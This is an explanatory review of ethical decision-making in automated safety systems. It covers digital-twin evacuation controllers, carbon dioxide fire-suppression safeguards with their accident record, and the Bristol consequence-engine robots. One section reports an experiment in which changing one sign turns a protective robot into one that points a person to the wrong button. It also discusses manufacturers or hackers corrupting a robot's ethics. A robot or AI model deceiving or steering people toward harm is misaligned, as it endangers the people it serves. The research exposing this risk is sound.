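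The factory is a better argument for deciding at run time, because nobody can know at design time where two fires will start. A fixed rule to go west would send people toward a fire if one started beside the west door. But the plant might not need a simulation if it followed a rule such as "send people to the exit furthest from any detected fire", which uses live data but no forecast. Trentesaux and Karnouskos remark that the positions of the two fires already make the west exit look best. They did not test such a rule, so it is unclear how many more lives, if any, the digital twin would save.

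The simulations also do not compare a controller built in from the start with the same controller added later, and a claim about the design phase would need that comparison. Trentesaux and Karnouskos also make a moral argument that does not depend on the numbers. If designers could use available technology to locate workers and guide them out, but install only a siren, they have made an ethical choice and should have to justify it. This is convincing, although designers might justify the siren on the grounds that the guidance is too unreliable.

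### How often the controller can afford to be wrong

Two illustrative calculations show how reliable it would have to be. Both assume the simulated casualty figures are accurate and add an error that the simulations left out.

Suppose a burning train might break down midway through the tunnel, and that a breakdown would kill 60 people, an invented figure. If the chance of a breakdown is *p*, driving on would kill 60*p* + 6(1 − *p*) people on average, while stopping at once would kill 27. Driving on is better only while *p* is below 21/54, or about 39 per cent. If a breakdown killed all 90 passengers, the limit would fall to 25 per cent. Either limit leaves a fair margin for a train that can keep rolling while it burns, as the Japanese fire tests of the 1970s were meant to show it could. The margin is much smaller for a train whose power supply runs along the tunnel roof above the fire.

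In the factory, suppose the controller's only possible mistake is to send everyone east, and that it does so with probability *q*. The expected number of deaths with guidance is then 25*q* + 5(1 − *q*), against nine with the plain alarm, so guidance is better only while *q* is below 20 per cent. Compared with the alarm, correct guidance saves four people and the mistake kills 16 more, so the controller must be right four times for every mistake to break even. If the mistake were to send people north instead, the limit would be about 36 per cent.

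If only half the workers follow the advice, and the rest behave as they would after a plain alarm without getting in anyone's way, good advice saves two people instead of four and bad advice causes eight extra deaths instead of 16. The possible benefit is smaller, but the limit is still 20 per cent.

A designer could program the controller to give directions only when it estimates that the chance of sending people the wrong way is well under 20 per cent, and otherwise to sound only the alarm. The controller would then need a reliable estimate of its own error, which is difficult to obtain for a kind of fire that has never happened in that building.

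### Time to simulate

Trentesaux and Karnouskos assume that the controller can finish its simulations within moments of detecting a fire. They acknowledge that it would have to repeat the simulations as the fire develops, and suggest saving time by training the system on many scenarios in advance.

The detailed simulators that fire engineers use are far too slow for this. In *Leveraging AI modelling for FDS with Simvue* (2025), Panayis, Field and colleagues put a typical run at 500 to 1,000 core hours (running time multiplied by the number of processor cores) and say car parks and subways need considerably more. Even if 1,000 cores shared the work perfectly, a typical run would take between half an hour and an hour, and the Kitaguni was less than nine minutes from the exit when it stopped.

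Panayis and colleagues trained a neural network that reproduced the simulator's temperatures for fires in an eight-storey building several orders of magnitude faster. At 10,000 times the speed, a run of 500 core hours would take three minutes on one core. But they tested the network on only one building, so a designer could not assume it would work in a tunnel or a factory without more training.

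Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *AIoT-powered fire safety* (2026) describes a system that uses a few sensors to reconstruct the temperatures throughout a space and forecast them up to 60 seconds ahead. It does this in under half a second, which is fast enough for live use. The forecasts were 92 per cent accurate in tests on both simulated and real fires. A minute's warning could help a factory's controller choose an exit, since a person can walk about 70 m in that time. It is much less useful for a train, which covers only 1 km in a minute at 60 km/h. The system also runs on a cloud server, which a train deep in a tunnel may not be able to reach.

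The 92 per cent refers to temperatures, so it can't be compared directly with the 20 per cent limit for wrong directions. A forecast that is slightly wrong everywhere can still identify the best exit, but an error in one crucial corridor can lead to a wrong direction even if almost all the rest is right.

A simpler model is another way to save time. *Hazard- and Fairness-Aware Evacuation with Grid-Interactive Energy Management* (2025) describes an evacuation controller that models a building as a network and calculates how smoke and heat spread along it. The controller can update its routes every few seconds or more often. In simulated near-worst cases, people got out faster than with other AI-based methods. Detailed fire simulators are too slow to run inside the control loop, so the paper recommends keeping them for checking designs.

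Designers could also run the slow simulations before the train enters service and store the answers. Fifteen cars where a fire might start, 50 positions in the tunnel and three levels of crowding would give 2,250 combinations for each stopping place. At 500 core hours each, that is about 1.1 million core hours, or roughly five days on 10,000 cores. In an emergency, the controller would only have to look up the answer. An inspector could also examine the whole table beforehand. The table would miss anything the designers left out, such as a jammed door, but it may be the better choice for a train on a known line.

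### Faulty sensors and outdated plans

A digital twin with wrong data can be worse than no twin. Trentesaux and Karnouskos warn that a faulty sensor could lead the controller to steer people away from a safe route. Fires also tend to destroy the nearest sensors, so the data may be least reliable in the most dangerous areas.

The controller in *Hazard- and Fairness-Aware Evacuation with Grid-Interactive Energy Management* has some protection against this. It overstates the predicted hazard to allow for uncertainty, and its parts can keep working separately if data arrive late or a connection fails. But overstating the hazard may lead it to close a route that people could have used.

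The building plan may be wrong even if every sensor works. Tan and Hoffmann (2026), in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, write from experience at ABB, a large maker of industrial equipment. They report that companies overhaul their factories every few years without updating the engineering data. The twin might then send workers down a corridor where somebody has since installed a machine. They add that a detailed physical model of every machine would cost too much, and that production systems are too complex to simulate physically in real time. A factory with guided evacuation would therefore need someone to check the plan against the building after every change.

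Mistakes in everyday use matter as well. According to Tan and Hoffmann, plant operators and maintenance technicians will switch software off the first time it gives them a false result they can't explain. One bad instruction during a fire drill could lead staff to switch off a factory's guidance system well before there is a fire.

### Tracking workers, and deciding who leaves first

Simulating an evacuation requires data on where people are when the alarm sounds, so the plant has to track them every working day. Trentesaux and Karnouskos call this a paradox, since a system meant to behave ethically would require detailed monitoring that is itself ethically doubtful. The monitoring would also have to comply with data protection law.

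Their examples extend the monitoring beyond guiding people out of a fire. They suggest that a plant could also alert managers when a worker's temperature rises above 39°C, tell a team leader about too many awkward movements, and call a guard if two workers shout, run or fight. Each function has a plausible benefit, but a manager could use the same data to see who works slowly or takes long breaks. *Design and Use of Human Operator Digital Twins in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* gives an example of an apparently beneficial process that ends up serving harmful purposes. Tan and Hoffmann report that workers and works councils already fear surveillance and job losses from industrial AI.

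Designers can reduce this loss of privacy. The factory simulation uses people's positions but does not need their names, so the plant could work with anonymous counts for each area and delete them after a few minutes. *Intelligent emergency digital twin system for monitoring building fire evacuation* (Ding, Zhang and Huang, 2023) proposes an evacuation system based on computer vision, partly because conventional surveillance cameras do not protect privacy. A rule that sends people to the exit furthest from any fire needs no data about workers. The case for tracking therefore depends on how many more lives a simulation would save than such a rule. Trentesaux and Karnouskos did not measure this difference.

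Trentesaux and Karnouskos also point out that a system guiding people to safety in effect decides who leaves first and who waits at greater risk. Their simulations don't address this because they count only totals. When workers are directed to the west exit, five die instead of nine, but the five may include someone who stood near another door and would have survived a plain alarm. If so, the advice has transferred risk to that person. Menon and Alexander want developers to justify such transfers even when total risk falls. A train that drives on with its doors shut may also transfer risk to passengers near the fire.

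*Hazard- and Fairness-Aware Evacuation with Grid-Interactive Energy Management* describes a controller that gives vulnerable people explicit priority. It plans their routes first, allows them less exposure to smoke and heat than others, and slightly adjusts the flow of people at bottlenecks. The building's operators choose how much weight to give fairness relative to speed, and an auditor can check the setting. Somebody still has to decide how much delay for the majority is acceptable, but they can decide before a fire and must express the decision as a number.

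Giving priority to vulnerable people conflicts with anonymous counting, because the system must know who has difficulty walking or breathing. One compromise would be to let workers who want priority carry a tag, while the system counts everyone else anonymously. Some people who need help would probably refuse the tag to avoid revealing a health condition to their employer.

### Research on factory ethics since 2021

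Trentesaux and Karnouskos wrote partly in response to a lack of interest among engineers. In an earlier paper on the train case, *Ethical Behaviour Aspects of Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), they observed that engineering teams often treat ethical behaviour as an add-on. In *The emergence of ethics engineering in industrial cyber-physical systems* (2022), Leitão and Karnouskos surveyed the literature and still found that ethics was new to most industrial applications. In a lecture reviewing the field, *Ethics in Smart Manufacturing* (2025), Liu says that "very few researchers work on Ethics Engineering."

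In the closest successor to the factory case, *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Industrial CPS*, Liu and Bril El Haouzi (2023) modelled a fire in a factory with three exits. Their system gives each ethical rule a severity, 10 for avoiding deaths and 3 for avoiding injuries, and multiplies it by a probability. For each plan, it adds up the results for the rules the plan would break, and it prefers the plan with the lowest total. Liu and Bril El Haouzi then used formal verification to check, for example, that production does not start while the system believes there is a fire.

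This scoring distinguishes injuries from deaths, but if each broken rule is counted only once, a plan that kills one worker scores the same as a plan that kills ten. Trentesaux and Karnouskos count people, but their temperature threshold ignores injuries. A usable measure would need to count people and distinguish injuries from deaths, and its designers would have to justify how many injuries they treat as equal to one death.

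Liu is now working on a "digital ethical twin", a digital twin that checks its own decisions against ethical principles. In one example, a transport robot takes a longer route through a factory because fewer people work along it. Liu is pursuing the idea because users don't trust the decisions of digital twins, and very few twins control physical equipment directly. *Towards the Formal Verification of Ethical Decision-Making in Digital Ethical Twins (DETs)*, a thesis proposal from the project, says that researchers have often verified only "toy examples", and counts the 2023 factory as one.

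So far, evidence on guided evacuation also comes largely from simulation. In *An Integrated Digital Twin Framework and Evacuation Simulation System for Enhanced Safety*, Almatared (2024) found that guidance from a digital twin raised evacuation efficiency by an average of 20.9 per cent across three fire scenarios. This suggests that directions can help, but it does not show how people would respond to them in a real fire.

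Other projects aim to help people decide better instead of leaving decisions to a machine. Trentesaux now coordinates a project with the bearing manufacturer NTN Europe, described in ANR's *Ethical risks management in Industry 4.0*, to develop software that helps operators and managers identify ethical risks in a running factory. The project began in March 2024 with 631,106 euros of public funding over 42 months. In *Ethics in manufacturing*, Bozzelli, Lutters and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure in which people define an ethical problem, compare possible decisions and evaluate the result. Nobody could work through it during a fire, but designers could use it when writing a controller's rules.

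Bozzelli and colleagues also surveyed 45 people at the first meeting of a working group on manufacturing ethics, and concluded from the survey that companies often treat ethics as secondary in design. Only 25 per cent of those surveyed had received any training in the subject. People who attend such a meeting are probably more interested in ethics than most engineers, so the share may be even lower elsewhere.

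The growing use of AI in factories has made approval harder. In *The Need for Systematic Approaches in Risk Assessment of Safety-Critical AI-Applications* (2025), Wolny, Vock and colleagues, who work for German public authorities and a research institute, report substantial difficulties in assessing and certifying AI in safety-critical machinery. Tan and Hoffmann describe a newer risk from generative AI that advises plant operators. Such a system could speed up emergency response, but an operator could also ask it how to run the plant in an unsafe state that looks more profitable. A controller that intervenes only after a fire alarm would act too late to prevent that.

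## Carbon dioxide fire suppression: a safety system that can kill the people in the room

Long before Trentesaux and Karnouskos simulated a factory that directed its own evacuation, engineers were installing fire extinguishing systems that could kill anyone still in the room. A total-flooding carbon dioxide system fills a closed space, such as a ship's engine room, with enough gas to put out a fire anywhere in it. Its designers decide in advance how long to delay the gas, and a timer applies that delay no matter who is inside, without an ethical layer or any forecasting.

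### Why the gas that stops the fire also kills

Carbon dioxide suppresses fire by absorbing heat, which leaves the burning vapours too cool to keep reacting, and by diluting the oxygen. *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* (2000), a review by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes heat absorption as the main effect and dilution as a minor one. But *Review of the Use of Carbon Dioxide Total Flooding Fire Extinguishing Systems* (Wickham, 2003), a study that EPA sponsored, describes dilution as the main effect.

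Either way, the system must release a lot of carbon dioxide. The minimum design concentration, which includes a margin, is 34 per cent by volume for methane, 36 per cent for propane and 75 per cent for hydrogen. *MGN 354*, a British guidance note for ships, calls for about 35 per cent in an engine room within two minutes.

A person who breathes more than 17 per cent carbon dioxide loses consciousness and dies within about a minute. At 10 to 15 per cent, people lose consciousness within several minutes. Stopping a methane fire takes 25 per cent, even before designers add a safety margin, so they cannot choose a concentration that puts out the fire and spares the occupants.

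Carbon dioxide is toxic and disrupts the central nervous system. This is a greater danger than the lack of oxygen, because when methane stops burning, the air still contains 15.7 per cent oxygen, about as much as a person gets at 2,400 m above sea level. Wickham was surprised by how many people thought that carbon dioxide killed only by displacing oxygen.

For about two decades, shipowners had a better option in Halon 1301, which became popular in the 1970s. It put out fires at concentrations that people could survive, and it cost less than carbon dioxide. But it destroyed ozone, and after its production ended in 1994, many shipowners went back to carbon dioxide.

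### Time for the fire or time for the people

Releasing the gas at once limits the damage and may save people elsewhere, such as a ship's crew, who have nowhere to go if an engine room fire spreads. Waiting lets the people inside leave, but the fire keeps growing. Fire engineers often assume that a fire's heat output rises with the square of time. On that assumption, a fire detected one minute after it starts has nearly twice the heat output 20 seconds later, and 16 times the output after a three-minute wait.

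Industries have settled this conflict differently. In Japan's mechanical car parks, the system releases the gas automatically after a delay of at least 20 seconds. In a large ship's engine room, the crew leave, shut off the fuel, close the vents and count heads. The master or chief engineer then gives permission, and someone operates two separate controls. That starts another delay, with an alarm that typically sounds for three minutes.

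The people who choose a carbon dioxide system rarely work in the spaces it protects. In a letter that Wickham reproduces, Bella Maranion of EPA argued that the owner saves money while the workers bear the risk. This is the kind of risk transfer that Menon and Alexander want designers to justify. But Maranion went too far in suggesting that workers might bear only risk, because they also benefit when the gas puts out a fire. Wickham found reports of 52 engine room fires between 1991 and 2002 that involved carbon dioxide systems. The gas put out the fire in 39 of them, and in eight it failed or never reached the fire. The outcome was unclear in the other five reports.

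### What each safeguard assumes about people

US workplace rules require an alarm before discharge on practically every carbon dioxide system, but the alarm protects people only if they hear it, understand it and know the way out. EPA points out that American authorities do not require warning signs in any language other than English. An alarm can also fail along with the electronics that control it, so NFPA 12, the National Fire Protection Association's standard for carbon dioxide systems, calls for one that runs on the pressure of the gas.

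The time delay works only if everyone inside is conscious, mobile and free to leave. US Coast Guard rules for passenger ships set a minimum of 20 seconds for larger systems. NFPA 12 instead calls for owners to time practice evacuations, including the time people need to recognise the signal. A practice run may still underestimate the time needed, because people move more slowly in smoke. Once the gas starts to flow, noise, poor visibility and the effects of carbon dioxide on the brain make escape even harder.

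The standard's 2008 edition allows an exception to the delay, according to ORR Protection's *Fire Suppression Bulletin* (2019), which reproduces parts of that edition. An owner may omit the delay if waiting would put people at unacceptable risk or do unacceptable damage to critical equipment, but must then lock the system out whenever anyone is in the room. This requirement puts the safety of people in the room above that of the equipment, even though the lockout leaves both without automatic protection from a fire.

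A lockout valve physically blocks the pipe during maintenance. It works even if the electronics fail or a worker slips and steps on the release valve, as happened on a US Navy supply ship. But somebody has to close it before the work and reopen it afterwards. Several ship operators and others warned the Coast Guard that a crew might forget to reopen it and find out only during a fire. NFPA 12 deals with this by requiring supervision of the valve, so that the system signals when someone has left it closed. The 2008 edition requires this for manual systems as well as automatic ones, unless the local authority waives it.

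A closed valve can also limit the harm from an unexpected fault. A 2018 report by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), *Unintentional release of carbon dioxide from fixed fire-extinguishing systems on ro-ro vessels*, describes leaks on two ships in 2016 and 2017. On both ships, the main distribution valve stayed shut and kept the gas out of the engine room, and nobody was hurt.

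Odorant, usually oil of wintergreen, warns people about gas that has lingered or drifted into another room. It helps only if they recognise the smell and have time to act on it, so it is little use to someone in the middle of a full discharge. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported a case in which the smell alerted a security guard to a dangerous concentration of gas that had drifted outside the protected room.

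According to the insurer AXA XL, NFPA 12 has banned new total-flooding systems from normally occupied rooms since its 2005 edition, with some exceptions. The ban does not cover normally empty rooms, but people may be inside them when the gas is released. Electricians, cleaners and maintenance crews work in these rooms, often close to the equipment that releases the gas.

With alternative agents, safety depends less on how the occupants behave, but the owner must be willing to pay more. For a 1,000 m³ engine room, Wickham put the cost of a carbon dioxide system at $19,000, compared with $29,000 for the halocarbon FM-200, $34,000 for the inert gas mixture Inergen and $65,000 for water mist, which became more competitive in larger rooms. Halocarbons can also break down into a corrosive acid in an intense fire. The US Navy nevertheless stopped putting carbon dioxide systems in new combat ships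 after a 1992 accident on the USS Sumter, in which the gas killed two of three sailors servicing a system in a paint locker. The sailors had skipped three of the four preliminary steps.

### The accident record

The EPA searched accident databases and asked insurers, navies and fire engineers for their records. It found 51 incidents from 1975 to the late 1990s that killed 72 people and injured 145. Another 11 incidents from before 1975 bring the totals to 119 deaths and 152 injuries. The table uses figures from Wickham to group the 35 incidents from 1975 onward whose circumstances were clear.

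| Circumstances of the release | Incidents | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance on or near the system | 17 | 27 | 29 |
| Fire | 7 | 25 | 15 |
| Testing or training | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| False alarm | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| Faulty part or installation | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Operator error | 2 | 1 | 4 |

EPA emphasises maintenance, which accounts for about half of these incidents, but the seven releases during fires killed almost as many people. Deaths from gas released during fires are probably undercounted, because fire records seldom show whether the fire or the gas killed someone. EPA also left out discharges that hurt nobody, so its figures can't be used to calculate the risk per discharge. One aluminium company alone averaged about 600 discharges a year.

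The most recent accident on EPA's list happened at a government laboratory in Idaho on 28 July 1998. Thirteen workers were switching off circuit breakers for maintenance when the system discharged carbon dioxide without an alarm. Eight got out unaided and rescuers brought out the other five, but one worker died.

Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's *Review of the Code Compliance, Design, and Installation of the CO2 Fire* (1999) attributes the discharge to a hidden defect in the electronic control panel, which could release the gas at random when it switched from mains to battery power. Two testing organisations had approved the panel, and the system's power had been disconnected ten times in the previous 16 months without trouble. The review found that no rule required a lockout, because the crew were not working on the gas system and knew how it operated. However, no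 alarm sounded, so this knowledge was little help to them. The contractor that ran the site wrote the review, so it had an interest in blaming the panel.

In a later accident, on 27 July 2000, an employee of a securities firm was inside a locked vault in New York and pulled a fire alarm on the wall. This set off both the warning and the carbon dioxide, and the employee, unable to leave, died. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, investigated the death through its Manhattan office and then warned about such vaults in a bulletin titled *Total Flooding Carbon Dioxide (CO2) Fire Extinguishing System*.

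### Changing systems already in service

Unusually, NFPA 12 required changes to existing systems as well as new ones. Its 2008 edition gave owners until 31 December 2008 to add warning signs, lockout valves, and alarms and delays driven by gas pressure. Signs are easy to add, but a valve and a timer add resistance to the pipework, so engineers have to check that enough gas will still reach the room and may need to replace other parts. The ban on carbon dioxide systems in normally occupied rooms did not apply to existing systems, which could stay if they had the valve, alarm and delay.

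It is unclear how many owners complied. NFPA 12 has legal force only where a government adopts it, and EPA noted in 2000 that compliance with the standard's suggested precautions varied from site to site. The effect on accidents is also unclear. In 2018 MAIB still quoted EPA's totals from 2000, which were 72 deaths and 145 injuries.

The U.S. Coast Guard proposed a similar retrofit in 2010 but later dropped it. The proposal would have required lockout valves and odorant on existing ships as well as new ones. Operators objected to the cost, and the final rule, *Carbon Dioxide Fire Suppression Systems on Commercial Vessels* (2012), covers only systems installed or altered after 9 July 2013.

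The Coast Guard valued preventing one death at $6.3 million. The original proposal would have cost about $1.4 million a year, so it needed to prevent 0.22 deaths a year to break even, or about three over 15 years. Between 1996 and 2010, the Coast Guard found only one carbon dioxide accident in the US commercial fleet, and nobody died in it. The retrofit looks hard to justify on that record, but a single discharge into a crowded engine room could kill more than three people, and marine systems worldwide had killed 55 people in 19 incidents since 1980.

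The final rule costs far less than the proposal, about $233,000 a year, because it applies to so few ships. The proposal would have added lockout valves to 3,204 existing systems. The final rule adds them to about 55 systems a year, nearly all on new ships. At that rate, fitting 3,204 systems would take about 58 years.

### Should a system that senses people decide on release?

With a fixed delay, the fire has extra time to grow when the room is empty, and the system still releases the gas when someone is trapped. A system that could sense people might avoid both errors. For normally empty rooms where fires grow quickly, Industrial Risk Insurers, which covers large companies, has already suggested a delay that operates only when people are in the protected area.

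A sensor that blocked the gas would probably have saved the employee in the vault, and it would also protect maintenance workers who forget to close a valve. Germany's experience suggests that automatic release can be fairly safe. Most systems there release the gas automatically, even in occupied spaces, yet EPA found only one accident that didn't happen during a fire. EPA thinks certified installers and strict inspections may explain this, although German records also don't distinguish deaths caused by the gas from deaths caused by fire.

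SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea, by contrast forbids automatic release of total-flooding gas. A sensor may miss someone lying behind a boiler or hidden by smoke, whereas a ship's officer can count heads and ask who is missing. Sensors in the room also cannot detect people next door. During a test at the University of Iowa in 1994, the gas blew a door open and escaped into an adjacent area, and two people were injured. The Idaho accident is another reason for caution, because the defective panel had passed its approval tests.

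The risk to people in the room depends heavily on what the sensor is allowed to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person is in the room in 300 out of 1,000 fires, and that the sensor misses one person in 100. If the system skips the delay whenever the room appears empty, it puts out the fire sooner in the 700 empty rooms but releases gas on three people without warning. If it always keeps the alarm and delay, and uses the sensor only to block the gas, everyone still has the full delay to escape. If 15 of the 300 people could not get out in that time, the system would hold the gas back for nearly all of them.

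Using the sensor only to block the gas is therefore much easier to justify. But the system would still need a manual override, because a false detection could leave a fire burning in an empty room. Whoever controls the override may have to choose between one trapped person and everyone else on the ship. A rule that always keeps the gas off would protect the trapped person from the gas but not from the fire. The crew can largely avoid this choice if the shipowner pays for an extinguishing agent that people can survive.

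## A robot that predicts harm before it acts

An outcome-based ethical layer responds to who is in danger, unlike the fixed timer on a carbon dioxide system. Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built such a layer, which they call a consequence engine, and tested it on small physical robots that had to act while the danger developed. The engine works on the same principle as the digital twin that Trentesaux and Karnouskos simulated for fires.

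### The consequence engine

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an engine that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which could work without it. Starting from the current positions of the robot and everyone around it, the engine simulates each action the robot could take next. An evaluator scores the danger in each simulated outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and separate logic applies an ethical rule to the scores. If the robot's planned action scores badly, the engine blocks it and the controller takes a better-scoring action instead.

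Winfield and colleagues give the example of a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

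Under the rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the person. Here the person's danger score is 4 if the robot turns right and 10 for each of the other three actions, so the robot turns right and collides with the person at low speed. A robot that considered only its own safety would turn left or stand still.

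### One person at risk, then two

The experiments used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. A second e-puck stood in for the person. It drove straight toward the hole, which it could not detect, but it swerved to avoid obstacles. A motion-tracking system gave the protecting robot every robot's position, and a laptop ran the simulations. Every half second, the engine compared about 30 actions by simulating each one 10 seconds ahead.

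With one "person" at risk, the robot left its route, drove into the other robot's path and made it swerve away from the hole. The rescuing robot then carried on to its own goal. This worked in every run, though Winfield and colleagues do not say how many there were.

They then added a second stand-in, so that two "people" headed for the hole at about the same time. Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs in a blog post. The robot saved one of the two in 16 runs and both in three. In the other 14 it saved neither, although it had time to save one.

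The robot failed in those runs because it kept switching between the two stand-ins and reached neither in time. On the scale in the table, rescuing the first would leave them with dangers of 4 and 10, and rescuing the second would leave them with 10 and 4. Neither option is better, so tiny changes in position determined which one the engine chose. The engine also made a new choice every half second without using its last one. The robot did better when the stand-ins happened to start at slightly different times or places, because the engine then detected one danger first.

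Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two people because, they argued, such a rule needs an ethical basis rather than an engineering one. That is a good reason not to let a programmer decide whose life matters more. But the robot could have chosen by coin toss, which favours neither person. If it had then stuck to its choice, it would probably have saved someone in most of the 14 failed runs.

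A later version includes some protection against needless switching. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, put the layer on humanoid Nao robots. Once a second, it compared up to five actions and imposed the best one only if it scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best. If designers extended this version to two people in equal danger, the two rescues would score about the same and the layer might impose neither. It would be better for the layer to compare each new option with the rescue already under way and switch only for a clear improvement.

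The humanoid robot also took orders. Vanderelst and Winfield ranked its priorities after Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, with human safety first, obedience second and the robot's survival third. They tested four situations and plotted five trials of each. The robot avoided a dangerous spot unless it was ordered to go there. When the stand-in walked towards danger, the robot blocked its way, even if that meant interrupting an order, which it carried out afterwards.

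Both sets of experiments made rescue fairly easy. The humanoid protector could walk at 0.08 metres per second and the stand-in at 0.03. The stand-ins also predictably swerved or stopped when the robot got close, whereas a startled worker might walk around the robot or trip over it.

### One changed line of code

The predictions that let a robot protect someone can also help it harm them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Vanderelst and Winfield had two Nao robots play a game with two buttons, one right and one wrong. One robot had an ethical layer, and the other stood in for a person. Only the robot with the ethical layer had information about which button was right. It could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either one.

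For each action, the layer predicted where both players would end up and gave each of them a score that rose with their distance from the wrong button. Call these scores *q*(person) and *q*(robot). One line of code then set the value of the action:

- **Protective robot:** value = *q*(person)
- **Competitive robot:** value = *q*(robot)
- **Aggressive robot:** value = −*q*(person)

The protective robot stepped in only when the person was heading for the wrong button, and waved its arms to point out the right one. The competitive robot went to the right button itself, and could block the person's way to it. The aggressive robot pointed to the wrong button whenever the person was heading for the right one. Vanderelst and Winfield show just three runs for each starting choice, but they only needed to demonstrate that the change was possible. The protective and aggressive versions differ only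 by a minus sign, which could be added or dropped through the kind of typing error that Nallur warned about.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider three groups of people who might corrupt a robot's ethics. A manufacturer could hide self-serving behaviour in the code, much as Volkswagen did to cheat on diesel emissions tests. An owner or technician could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose, so Vanderelst and Winfield recommend against adjustable ethics settings. The most serious threat is a hacker who changes the rules for a whole fleet of driverless cars.

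One possible defence is for the robot to check its rules against a secure server. Vanderelst and Winfield's 2016 preprint suggested disabling a robot that failed the check, but in the 2018 version the robot would keep running without its ethical layer. In both versions, losing the connection to the server could trigger the fallback.

They also became more sceptical overall. In the preprint, they still advocated ethical robots, provided that legislation controlled misuse of the robots. In the final paper, they say the risk of tampering raises "serious doubts over the wisdom of embedding ethical decision making" in safety-critical robots.

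Vanderelst and Winfield argue that an ethical layer makes a car much easier to turn into a weapon, because it concentrates control of the car's behaviour in a few rules. They accept that cars without explicit ethics are also vulnerable, and a hacker who can rewrite the ethical layer can probably rewrite the rest of the software too. Their experiment doesn't test whether the layer makes an attack easier, since they were editing their own code. The danger is also smaller if the layer can only veto plans, because corrupting it can at worst leave the robot with the most harmful plan its planner proposed. A corrupted layer that generates actions can produce worse ones.

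Designers need to correct mistakes, so banning all edits would be impractical. Trentesaux and Karnouskos want to send new rules to every machine in a fleet, but a hacker would use the same route. A manufacturer could require independent approval and new tests for any change to the scoring, as for a change to the brakes. Even a simulation of the person and the hole would expose a reversed sign in the scoring, though it might miss a slight bias towards the manufacturer's customers.

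The scores are also hard to explain after an accident. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, kept the simulation but moved the ethical decision into explicit logical rules, which a computer can also check before the robot is used. They added a planner that generates protective actions when the robot's current goal offers none, and a recorder that logs the robot's reasoning for investigators.

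### Robot arms with duties as well as forecasts

Two studies from 2026 apply these ideas to robot arms, both in simulation. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, propose a controller that combines learned risk estimates with formal obligations. Their diagram of the robot includes a consequence engine. But the algorithm they give neither simulates actions nor applies any duties. It reads a written description of the task, and a language model trained on everyday moral judgements estimates the probability *p* that the task is unsafe. The controller then calculates a risk score:

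risk = 0.6*p* + 0.2 × (the model's uncertainty) + 0.2 × (the variance of its probabilities)

If the score reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose instead of doing the task. The last two terms are meant to account for uncertainty, but they can't change which of two tasks counts as riskier. With only two categories, safe and unsafe, the score always rises with *p*, so a threshold on *p* alone would produce the same decisions.

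In the test, the model classified about 73 per cent of the descriptions correctly. It accepted 419 of the 1,285 unsafe ones, about a third. Its errors on new examples grew as training went on, which suggests that it was memorising the training examples. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe the system as real-time but give neither timings nor the threshold. Since the model takes only text as input, it would not react to a worker who walked up to the arm unless somebody changed the description. The researchers plan to add cameras and proximity sensing.

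*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) combines forecasts with duties. A simulated arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine squares and must keep it out of the centre square, which stands for any forbidden area. The rules are written in a formal language for obligations and permissions that allows exceptions. For example, a green sign lifts the ban on the centre. If the cube enters illegally, another duty requires the arm to push it out.

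Before each push, a learned model predicts from a camera image where the cube will end up, and the system checks that prediction against the rules. Waldner and colleagues compared three versions of the robot arm in 400 runs each. One version discarded every push that it predicted would break a rule. It kept the cube out of forbidden squares in 64.7 per cent of runs, 5.9 times as often as a second version that ignored the rules, but reached its goal in only 66.2 per cent. The third version weighed rule violations against progress. It reached the goal in 95.8 per cent of runs but kept the centre-square rule in only about 45 per cent.

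Most of the strict version's violations came from faulty predictions. When Waldner and colleagues gave it the cube's true position, it kept the rules in 93 per cent of runs. The predictions were off by 3.1 cm on average, about a quarter of a square, but one in a hundred was off by 19 cm or more, which is more than the width of a square. Adding a 4 cm safety margin around the cube raised compliance from 64.7 to 88.7 per cent, and the arm reached its goal more often. The duty to leave the centre applied 129 times, and false readings triggered it in 68 of those.

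The result also depends on what "in the centre square" means. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs of the strict version under different definitions. That version obeyed the ban in 94.8 per cent of runs if only the cube's midpoint counted, but in 65.5 per cent if any part of the cube counted. A legislator who wrote "keep out of the centre" might not realise that an engineer would have to choose between these readings.

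Checking the rules took only 16.6 milliseconds per decision, but planning took 12.5 seconds per push, long enough for a person to walk about 15 m. The forecasting in this design is therefore far too slow for an emergency.

### What an industrial machine would need

The 2014 robot's simulation was much faster because it was simpler. It ran at 600 times real time, so each half-second cycle gave the robot 300 seconds of simulated time, enough to follow 30 actions for 10 seconds each. A designer has to divide this time between looking further ahead, comparing more actions and allowing for uncertainty. Looking 20 seconds ahead would reduce the number of actions to 15. Testing each action against ten possible movements by the person, still over 10 seconds, would reduce it to three.

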